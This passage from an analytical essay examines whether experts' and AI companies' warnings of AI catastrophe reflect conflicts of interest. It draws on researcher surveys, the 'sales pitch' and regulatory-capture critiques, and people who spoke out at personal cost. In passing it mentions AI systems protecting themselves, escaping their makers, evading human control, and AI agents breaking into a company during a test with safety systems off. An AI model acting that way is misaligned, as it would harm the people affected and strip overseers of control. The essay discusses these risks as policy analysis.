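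The EU's rule also keeps most people who have seen unreleased systems off the panel. The Act partly makes up for this by letting the panel ask the European Commission to demand information from a company when the panel's work requires it, a power that resembles a court's. The UN panel, whose task is to summarise existing research, has no such power and will have to rely on what companies choose to publish.

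## What AI researchers report when grouped by employer

If experts' opinions depended only on who pays them, a novice could predict a researcher's estimate of AI risk from her job. Staff at AI companies own shares or draw salaries that depend on the product, and most professors don't, so the two groups should disagree. It is less clear which group should be more worried, because company shares create incentives in both directions. A wide gap either way would suggest that employers affect opinions, or that people choose employers who share theirs.

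### Industry and academia in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at five leading conferences or in one journal in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. In *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

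Respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Across three versions of the question, 51 percent put it at 10 percent or higher, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or higher. For the most general version, the median was 10 percent, twice the 2023 figure. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 percent in 2023 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) to 18.3 percent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when only a few change their minds. The response rate also fell from 15 to 10 percent, so part of the rise may come from a change in who answered.

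Portfolio gives no breakdown by employer, but AI Impacts compared industry and academia in its 2023 data. Its *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports that researchers in both groups gave a median of at least 5 percent. That is enough to reject the idea that one group takes the danger seriously while the other thinks it negligible. The groups could still differ, for example with medians of 5 percent in industry and 10 percent in academia. "Industry" also includes people with very different stakes, such as an engineer at a bank and a researcher who owns OpenAI shares.

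Individual researchers disagree widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a post sponsored by Mechanize, the commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1, 10 and 25 percent. Differences between employers could explain most of that spread only if, for example, answers from industry clustered near 1 percent and answers from academia near 25. That is unlikely if the two groups still answer much as they did in 2023.

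### Firms and universities in the London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey run from University College London in the summer of 2024. The team emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, 77 percent of them from people at universities or research organisations. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities, and sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk.

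Researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as one would expect given their stakes. Almost none of them named environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2 percent at universities. However, more of them named hype (7 percent, compared with 4 percent at universities) and jobs (9 percent, compared with 7 percent). Those answers seem to go against their employers' interests, but neither is strong evidence. The hype category also includes complaints that people exaggerate the danger. O'Donovan and colleagues give no p-value for the jobs gap, and with 51 categories to compare, two or three gaps would look significant by chance.

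On other questions the groups barely differed. About 47 percent of academics and 43 percent of industry researchers thought AI companies should train their models only on work whose creators have given permission. Such a rule would be expensive for many of the companies, so if commercial interest alone explained the answers, we would expect a much wider gap.

O'Donovan and colleagues do not report a difference between sectors in how often researchers named existential risk. But only about 126 people named it, and if they were spread across sectors in the same proportions as the full sample, fewer than 30 of them worked outside universities. A modest difference could go undetected in a group that small.

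Researchers' answers differed more by their beliefs about the technology than by employer. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Hype was the main worry of 10 percent of those who disagreed and 2 percent of those who agreed, a gap of 8 points, compared with 3 points between firms and universities. Those who agreed were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5 percent against 1) and to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Companies may encourage their staff to think such systems are inevitable, in which case some of the employer's influence would appear here as an effect of belief.

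Familiarity with the arguments may also affect how worried researchers are. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as protecting themselves. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. If they were unworried because they hadn't met the arguments, their opinion can be explained without a conflict of interest. But people who think a danger is silly rarely read about it, so their lack of concern may have come first. The larger AI Impacts survey of 2023 doesn't show the same pattern. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 percent, the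 same as everyone else.

### Why 51 percent and 3 percent can both be right

A researcher who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity may still worry most about misinformation, which she sees every day. She would count towards the 51 percent in the AI Impacts survey but not towards the 3 percent in the London survey who named existential risk. The same 100 people could produce both results if 51 of them gave a chance of at least 10 percent and 3 of those 51 named existential risk as their main worry.

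The 3 percent for existential risk looks small partly because no worry got more than 11 percent. Privacy got 4.0 percent and bias 4.5, and few people would conclude that AI researchers think those are unimportant. The way answers were sorted also lowers the figure. An answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" went into a separate category, although AI Impacts counts disempowerment along with extinction. Existential risk, disempowerment, alignment and control, advanced AI and unspecified fears about safety add up to 12 percent. That is an upper limit, because some answers fell into several categories and others were mild.

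AI Impacts' respondents ranked their concerns in much the same way. Portfolio reports that 83 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 46 percent thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, describes a survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. Most saw the main dangers in how people might use AI, but 64 percent found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

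O'Donovan and colleagues' 3 percent is poor evidence that researchers dismiss catastrophe, and AI Impacts' 51 percent is poor evidence that they are thinking about it. Both figures are accurate, but campaigners who quote only the larger one and critics who quote only the smaller one are being selective.

### Who answered, and who asked

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys suspect that worried people answer more often. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median between 40 and 60 percent when the audience at a public event at Harvard answered nearly the same question beforehand. The wording, the people and the date also differed from those of the surveys, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap.

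AI Impacts tries to prevent a skewed sample by writing to each researcher individually, describing the topic of the 2023 survey only as "the future of AI progress" and paying people to respond. It adds that about 95 percent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few people quit over the questions. Its best reply is that the median stays at 5 percent among respondents who had given the subject at most a little thought, a result that committed campaigners can't have produced.

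Indifferent researchers could still have ignored the invitation, and roughly nine in ten people did ignore the latest one. If people who put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be 34 percent instead of 51. If they were three times as likely, which would be quite severe self-selection, it would still be 26 percent.

The London survey is at least as exposed to self-selection. O'Donovan and colleagues put its response rate at 7.6 percent, counting everyone who started it, while AI Impacts puts it at 4 percent, counting only the responses analysed. O'Donovan and colleagues concede that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be typical.

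Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected other objections to the 2023 survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and guessed that busy senior people would be less likely to reply. She was invited and did not reply herself. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues respond to an earlier worry of this kind by saying that recruiting from six publications instead of two hardly changed the answers. But all six are technical, so this doesn't show what ethics researchers would have said.

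Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the survey after reading its questions. He thought many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction.

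AI Impacts answers that it used four different wordings in 2023, and all gave medians of 5 or 10 percent. Half the respondents also answered questions about everyday harms before the survey mentioned extinction. The similar medians show that the exact wording matters little, but all four versions still raise the idea of extinction, which is what Dietterich objects to. Wording mattered more in other questions from the same series. In the latest survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. For automating every occupation, which sounds almost the same, they gave 2098. Given that 56-year gap, the 10 percent figure is a rough expression of worry. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, but says they do refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

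AI Impacts has also received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both of which support work on existential risk. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little need to please anyone. She adds that much of it goes to respondents, at about $50 each, to get a fairer sample. It would be odd, she says, to spend so much on reducing a bias and then introduce it on purpose. This is a good answer to the charge that she rigged the results, but it doesn't address how funders influence research by choosing whom to pay. Donors who fear extinction are more likely to support a survey that asks about it, however honestly the surveyors work.

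O'Donovan and colleagues say AI Impacts' framing undermines the value of its findings, and they recommend that policymakers and AI researchers work together on harms that already worry the public instead of speculating about future ones. They belong to a department that studies science and society, and their recommendation fits the commitments of a scholar of public participation. A list of researchers' main worries can't show that the recommendation is right, because a less common worry may be about a worse danger. Readers can discount both teams' interpretations and still use their numbers, since both publish the questions they asked.

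### The people with the most at stake

Neither survey provides much evidence about the employees whose opinions should be most affected if commercial interests shape views on AI risk. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in AI Impacts' sample, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences it draws on.

The Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, published by SMARTmania, describes videos in which the nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more, and his colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company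 pays her. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews therefore show that some well-paid insiders are very worried, but not whether insiders are more worried than professors.

Leaders of the safety movement do give higher estimates. Before a 2026 meeting on existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median probability of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by the end of the century, compared with 10 percent among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The leaders' stake in the issue could explain the difference, but so could the fact that people join the movement because they are already worried.

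### A bias that every employer shares

The small differences between firms and universities are evidence against a purely commercial explanation, which predicts large ones. They are not evidence against a bias shared by the whole field, because researchers at both would give similar answers whether they all shared that bias or had none.

Universities are also a poor comparison group, because Abdalla and Abdalla found that many AI professors have taken money from large technology companies. Even professors with no company money gain students, grants and job offers when AI seems important. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, warns that surveys of experts may over-represent people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. That optimism could lead them to overestimate AI's dangers as well as its benefits,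 since both depend on how powerful the technology becomes.

AI researchers differ from the public much more than they differ from each other. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 9 percent of respondents thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28 percent of people in a British government survey. In a 2025 American survey by the Pew Research Center, which Portfolio cites, 56 percent of AI experts and 17 percent of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. Researchers may be more hopeful because they know more, because hopeful people are more likely to become AI researchers, or because their careers depend on AI.

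People who trained in AI and then left for unrelated work would make a better comparison. They know much of what researchers know but no longer gain from the field's importance. Someone would have to record their opinions before they left, because those who quit after losing faith in AI or becoming frightened of it would otherwise distort the result.

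## The claim that warnings of catastrophe are a sales pitch

Surveys seldom reach the executives whose warnings the public hears most, and they can't show why anyone speaks. Many critics think people obviously warn of catastrophe because it is good for business. Seymour, on the left, said this about Coxon and Hubinger, and conservatives and investors say it too.

The charge usually combines three claims. Warnings may advertise how powerful a company's product is, distract the public from harm that AI does now, and help large companies win rules that shut out rivals. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists and rejects all three. Each could be true without the others, and they fit together badly. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have no reason to ask for a law, and a company that wanted to avoid regulation would be foolish to frighten lawmakers.

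### Fear as an advertisement

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay about five dangers of AI, from systems that act on their own to extreme concentrations of wealth. Seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls the essay a "pitch deck", the slides that founders show investors. Saying that no technology in history has mattered more warns the public and also appeals to investors. The magazine found similar timing in May. On the day Axios reported Anthropic's latest warning, about AI systems that build their own successors, the Financial Times reported that the company hoped to raise tens of billions of dollars more.

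The dates are weaker evidence than they look. If a company closed three funding rounds a year and published six major warnings on random days, each warning would have about a 14 percent chance of coming within 17 days before a round, and the chance that at least one did would be about 60 percent. The press had also reported in early January, before the essay appeared, that Anthropic was in talks to raise $10 billion. The round ended up three times as large, though, and outsiders can't tell whether the essay helped.

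The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls such warnings "doom trolling". He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison shows how odd the warnings are, but not why they would sell anything. Fear can advertise a product only if the danger and the usefulness come from the same ability, which isn't true of a truck that catches fire. An AI system clever enough to escape its makers, though, is probably also clever enough to do a lawyer's paperwork.

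People who make this argument often use Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype", but Vinsel was complaining mainly about academics and journalists who accept a company's boasts and turn them into warnings. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* traces its author's discovery of the word to the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling to investors. A critic who warns that Facebook can control minds helps Meta sell advertising, because advertisers would love to control minds. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* later applied Vinsel's idea to fears of AI.

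A novice can sometimes check for criti-hype by asking where a critic learned what the system can do. A critic who warns that AI agents can break into companies can point to Hugging Face, which reported that it had been attacked this way. But a warning that AI will soon improve itself without human help may be based on a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who thinks this is more likely than not to happen by the end of 2028. If so, the critic is repeating a claim that also appeals to Anthropic's investors.

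### Whether companies behave as if fear sells

The companies that gain most from AI have mostly played down fears about it, which they would have little reason to do if fear sold AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook likened fears of an AI takeover to hysteria in 2016, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

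One of Newport's readers suggested that Google doesn't need the excitement because it already makes money. Start-ups, on this view, have to promise investors something enormous. The warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic could then still be advertising, but the two companies would be expected to warn less as they grow richer. Altman did for a while. His 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" mentioned disruption to jobs but not extinction. Yet in September 2026, when both companies were richer than ever, he and Amodei called for slowing down. A defender of the claim could answer that Anthropic still needed to attract investors, because it was about to ask the public for $81 billion.

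The people who sell shares in AI companies seem to regard alarm as a problem. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), from a minor outlet, reported in June that the companies' bankers wanted them to tone down the fear before their listings. Anthropic's prospectus listed unpredictable AI among the risks to investors, which is consistent with that report, although the law gives every company a reason to disclose risks. Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, thinks in *AI Could Be Dangerous* that Altman's predictions told investors they couldn't afford to miss the boom. But he also blames two years of such talk for much of the public's hostility to data centres, which the companies need. Still, a sales campaign can cause problems like these and make money overall.

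Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reports that AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage current employees from talking about extinction, mostly through social pressure and sometimes by withholding permission. He argues that a company using fear as a sales pitch wouldn't censor its own employees on the subject.

His inference is weaker than it sounds, because marketing departments also like to control who speaks. According to Axios, Hubinger said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control, which is not a message a publicist would choose. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and American securities law gives a company's lawyers good reason to keep employees quiet before a listing. Pressure on staff is therefore likely whether or not the company's warnings are sincere.

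Newport poses a dilemma about the companies' motives. Either they believe their products could do terrible harm, in which case they should stop at once and try to stop everybody else, or they don't believe it and are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He leaves out Marks's reason for carrying on, the fear that less responsible rivals would win. The New Republic, though suspicious, describes this predicament sympathetically. If one company stopped, its employees would go to competitors, its investors would sue and China would continue. Readers may think this is a poor excuse and still accept that people at the companies believe it.

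Another of Newport's readers compared AI companies to the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew that their business endangered people and carried on. But those companies hid what they knew, as companies with a dangerous product usually do. If a critic takes both hiding a danger and announcing it as signs of greed, nothing a company says could contradict the critic's theory.

### Drawing attention away from present harm

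Emily Bender and Alex Hanna are among the best-known critics to argue that talk of extinction is a distraction. In a 2023 essay for Scientific American, two years before their book *The AI Con*, they listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and pornographic deepfakes as existing dangers, and accused AI companies of steering regulators towards imaginary ones.

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He thinks AI companies have a new way to protect themselves from regulation, which is to flood public debate with possible future risks. A writer for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute uses an older name, "fear, uncertainty and doubt", for a tactic that keeps regulators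 away. The phrase originally described salespeople who made customers nervous about a rival's product. AI companies make people nervous about their own products, so the phrase fits them best when they warn about another company's models.

If the distraction claim is right, we would expect companies to warn about the distant future while resisting rules about the present. The best example is Time's June 2023 report that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act, even as Altman toured the world calling for regulation. In a 2022 paper for European officials, the company had argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not by itself a high-risk system.

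Most of the evidence suggests that companies also talk about the harm AI does now, which they would be expected to avoid if their warnings of catastrophe were meant to distract from it. Two days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic published a 154-page report on nine months of actual misuse. The blog post *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) records Amodei's view that the most valuable safety research also helps to solve the problems AI has today. *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* (Olson, 2026) points out that Altman has moved from talking about extinction to talking about unemployment, which Olson considers a better sales pitch. Because lost jobs are a near-term harm, this change is evidence against the claim that the warnings are a distraction, but it supports the claim that they are advertising.

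The companies are still selective about what they discuss. Executives have an obvious reason to talk more about replacing office workers, which makes a system sound worth buying, than about using other people's books or a town's water, which does not. It is doubtful that this protects the companies. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the studies that Häggström collected found no sign that extinction warnings reduced concern about present harms.

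### Rules that keep out rivals

Sacks made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture in October 2025, when he wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. He exaggerated the company's role, because legislators in every state had introduced AI bills that year, many of them about deepfakes, chatbots and hiring.

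Capture could work through the cost of compliance. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that audits, embedded evaluators and new legal duties require lawyers and compliance staff, whom the largest companies can easily afford. Suppose a law costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 20 percent for one that takes in $100 million.

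Companies have previously supported regulation that benefited them. *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026), from the partisan newsletter Malone News, recounts how the Chicago meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, they fought only over who would pay for it, and won. The new requirements also fell on smaller competitors. A company engaged in regulatory capture may therefore both support a law and try to weaken it.

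Capture should show up in the bills that companies support and oppose.

| Proposal | What it would do | Anthropic | OpenAI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Require safety plans and audits for models that cost over $100 million to train, with liability for disasters | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
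| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | Stop states from enforcing most of their own rules on AI | Amodei opposed it | Had asked the White House for relief from state rules | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Require published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Endorsed it | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Newsom signed it |
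| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Require safety plans and prompt reports of serious incidents | A co-founder criticised an early version; the company supported the final one | Supported the final version | Governor Hochul signed it; it takes effect in 2027 |

The two companies disagreed about three of the four proposals, which is hard to reconcile with a joint plot. OpenAI's president also helped fund the super PAC that opposes strict rules, while Anthropic funded the other side. Anthropic's record fits capture better, because it asked for changes and then gave its support, as the meatpackers did. But the heaviest duties in SB 53 fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company that large, the imaginary $20 million law would cost at most 4 percent of revenue. Amodei pointed to the revenue threshold in his answer to Sacks, and added that hurting start-ups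 would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's customers.

California's SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, came closer to what critics fear. It would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. A large company could have benefited greatly from this arrangement, but the bill's best-known backer was a nonprofit, Fathom.

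OpenAI suddenly dropped its opposition to four California bills in September 2026, the week that Coxon resigned, AI Central reports. Newsom signed two of them, giving the state the country's first framework for independent AI audits. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, wrote that the "policy window" was open for now and that the company intended to use it. AI Central complains that none of the proposed remedies addresses the cause of the Hugging Face break-in, which happened when OpenAI ran a test with its safety systems switched off.

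That complaint is fair, but the timing also has another explanation. A few days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence. A company that had just caused an international incident would naturally prefer audits to a ban. That motive is also commercial, but it is different from wanting to keep competitors out.

### Slowing everyone at once

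The rivals who worry American AI companies most are probably the developers of open-weight models, rather than small start-ups. Customers can download these models, which are mostly Chinese, and run them on their own computers. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that the best open models are only about four months behind the best closed American ones. Mozilla promotes open software, so it has a reason to like that figure. The article also quotes Kristy Loke of King's College London, who finds it suspicious that companies called for a slowdown just as these models were undercutting their prices. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". Both also think the companies' fears are genuine.

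Simple arithmetic shows why Loke is suspicious. Suppose a company is four months ahead of a rival. If it alone halves its pace, the rival catches up in eight months. If a law halves the pace of both, the rival needs eight months to reach the point where the leader is today, which doubles the leader's lead in time. A user on X made the same point when he retitled Amodei's essay "We Must Regulate My Competition".

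A leading company that was sincerely afraid would ask for the same law, because if it slowed down alone, it would lose its lead to a company that might care less about safety. Asking for a law that slows every company is therefore almost no evidence of motive. The sacrifices a company makes before any law exists are better evidence. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article, quotes Amodei's statement that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead, but only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started.

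Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or by outside organisations that the agencies license. Hot Air's main charge is that Anthropic's friends would run this system, because Anthropic, its investors and the effective altruism movement control the outside organisations. Some evaluators do depend on donors with shares in Anthropic, but that falls well short of control, and a government could refuse to license anyone with such ties. The charge would be much more convincing if Anthropic's lobbyists opposed a rule like that.

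Some accelerationists who fear regulatory capture accept that the warnings are sincere. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* grants that most of those who warn believe what they say, but objects that they think only they should be in charge. People can sincerely believe in a danger and still write rules that favour themselves, perhaps without noticing, as the psychologists in Murrie's study favoured the side that hired them.

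### Alexander's replies

Alexander gives three replies to claims of this kind. The first is that experts without ties to the large companies are "just as concerned" as those who have them. He cites the AI Impacts survey, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on the methods behind modern AI. This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the worry. But AI Impacts' published comparison of industry and academia is too rough to show that the two groups are equally concerned, and it barely covers the leading companies.

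Some of Alexander's independent witnesses are also less independent than he suggests. He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for ten years and, as Alexander himself says, quit to speak out. Christiano, whom Alexander lists among those who left, had joined OpenAI's board about a month before the article appeared. Alexander also has a position to defend, since he and another of his witnesses, Daniel Kokotajlo, helped to write *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI could end in catastrophe.

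He next replies that company leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. His main evidence is an October 2013 conversation between Yudkowsky and Amodei, who was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. They discussed the strategy of Yudkowsky's nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the edited transcript, and Amodei spends much of it doubting Yudkowsky.

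Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learned to make people smile and ended up covering everything with smiley faces. Amodei called it "a very strangely written AI". He suggested that many systems capable of ending the world would first make mistakes that stopped them, so safety and competence might go together to some degree. According to MIRI's summary (2014), he found failures like the smiley-face one implausible and thought it should not be too hard to examine the inner workings of an AI that only answers questions. He did agree that an AI could in principle pursue a goal as worthless as making paperclips, and that predicting a general AI would be much harder than building a Mars rover.

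The transcript shows that Amodei took the danger seriously when no AI company was paying him. But he didn't give his present warnings in it, and he seems to have been less alarmed then than he is now. His alarm grew along with his stake, as we would expect if the warnings were a sales pitch. It also grew while AI systems learned to do things that no system could do in 2013, so the timing alone can't show which change mattered more.

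The evidence from 2017 is stronger. Amodei then worked at OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit, and he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he hoped the organisations building AI could cooperate on safety. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Amodei hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept asking how this would help them raise money and win. Amodei's 2026 proposals look much like Hedley's, so he is unlikely to have thought of them to protect Anthropic's share price.

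A sincere, long-held belief can still become commercially useful. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if people were going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk already feared AI, and he became OpenAI's most important early donor. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, had been worried about AI for years. Altman and Amodei may have been sincere with both men, but fear of AI still helped raise the money that started their companies.

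Alexander's last reply is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". The warnings have not made the industry popular. Mowshowitz quotes a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. But companies sometimes run campaigns that backfire, and a warning that repels voters may still attract investors. The industry's unpopularity shows at most that a clever company would not have planned the warnings as a sales pitch.

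### Krueger's testimony

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who has long worked on AI safety, made a similar case to Canadian members of Parliament. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he called the claim that extinction warnings are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because the concern is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. He is right about the dates. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control eventually. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that would design better machines, and added that people would need to keep them under control.

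This refutes the idea that the companies made up the danger. But advertisers usually exploit fears that already exist, and one that films and novels have spread would be easier to use than a new one. Krueger accepts that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. He thinks most are desperate, because they are close to building something that scares them and don't believe anyone can stop the race. He adds that some also want to make a lot of money, and that some would welcome AI as humanity's successor. Krueger also has a cause that benefits if people believe him, because he wants governments to restrict access to the chips the race depends on.

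### If the sales motive were proved

Suppose a court released Anthropic's internal emails, and they showed that its executives warned of catastrophe only to raise money. A novice should ignore those executives' warnings, as she would a fully captured expert's. How far her opinion should move depends on what else she has heard. If she first put the risk at 20 percent, then heard warnings from an interested executive (with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6) and an independent expert (with a ratio of 4), she would be at 61 percent. Ignoring the executive's warning would bring her down to 50. She should return to 20 only if the expert had merely been repeating the executive.

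The emails would also be a reason for her to give less weight to the executives' claims that their next model is safe or that they are the right people to build it, because people who frighten the public for money would probably also reassure it for money. She should check how much of the independent expert's case rests on the company's unpublished results, and discount that part as well. Tests that outsiders have repeated and break-ins that the victims reported would be as informative as before.

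The emails would not be direct evidence about whether AI could kill everyone. In *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, Goble (2026) takes seriously the investor Michael Burry's dismissal of the warnings as "hype and puffery", but points out that "a real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist".

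## People who warned or reassured at a cost to themselves

When an executive warns of catastrophe while his company sells shares, a novice can't easily tell whether he means it. Someone who gives up money, a job or friends over the same opinion is more likely to be sincere, and several people in the AI dispute have done so. To judge how much weight to give their views, she needs to know what they expected to lose when they spoke and what they still stood to gain.

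### Leaving a company to speak

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He had thought that general AI was decades away and now expected it sooner. He has put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. He was 75 and had sold Google a small company for $44 million ten years earlier, so losing his salary can't have hurt him much. The warning hurt his pride more, since he told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work.

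He also wrote that Google had acted very responsibly, so he was not retaliating against the company. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute complained that he had not stood by Timnit Gebru and others who had taken greater risks at Google much earlier in their careers. She may be right about his courage, but her complaint isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. The company's exit papers required him to promise not to criticise it. He refused, risking vested shares that he estimated made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the terms soon afterwards, so he seems to have lost nothing, but he didn't know that would happen when he refused.

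Kokotajlo has since become one of the best-known forecasters of AI catastrophe, and in 2026 he testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI. When *AI 2027* appeared, Ali Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected that the forecast had little basis in scientific evidence. Kokotajlo's sacrifice is not evidence against that objection, because Farhadi was not accusing him of insincerity.

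Jacob Coxon's case is harder to interpret, because he gave up one set of shares and kept another. He joined Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned on 8 September. His first shares there would have vested in November, the month the company's listing made most of his former colleagues multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

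Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI. On 9 November the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich asked him whether they hurt his credibility. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon agreed they were "blood money", admitted that he liked money, and said he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything. People on social media mocked him, and within days he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, as The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports. He has not said which ones. He also plans to work for a nonprofit, so the money may go to the field that employs him. The promise is weaker evidence of sincerity than his decision to give up his Anthropic shares, because it also gave him a way out of the ridicule.

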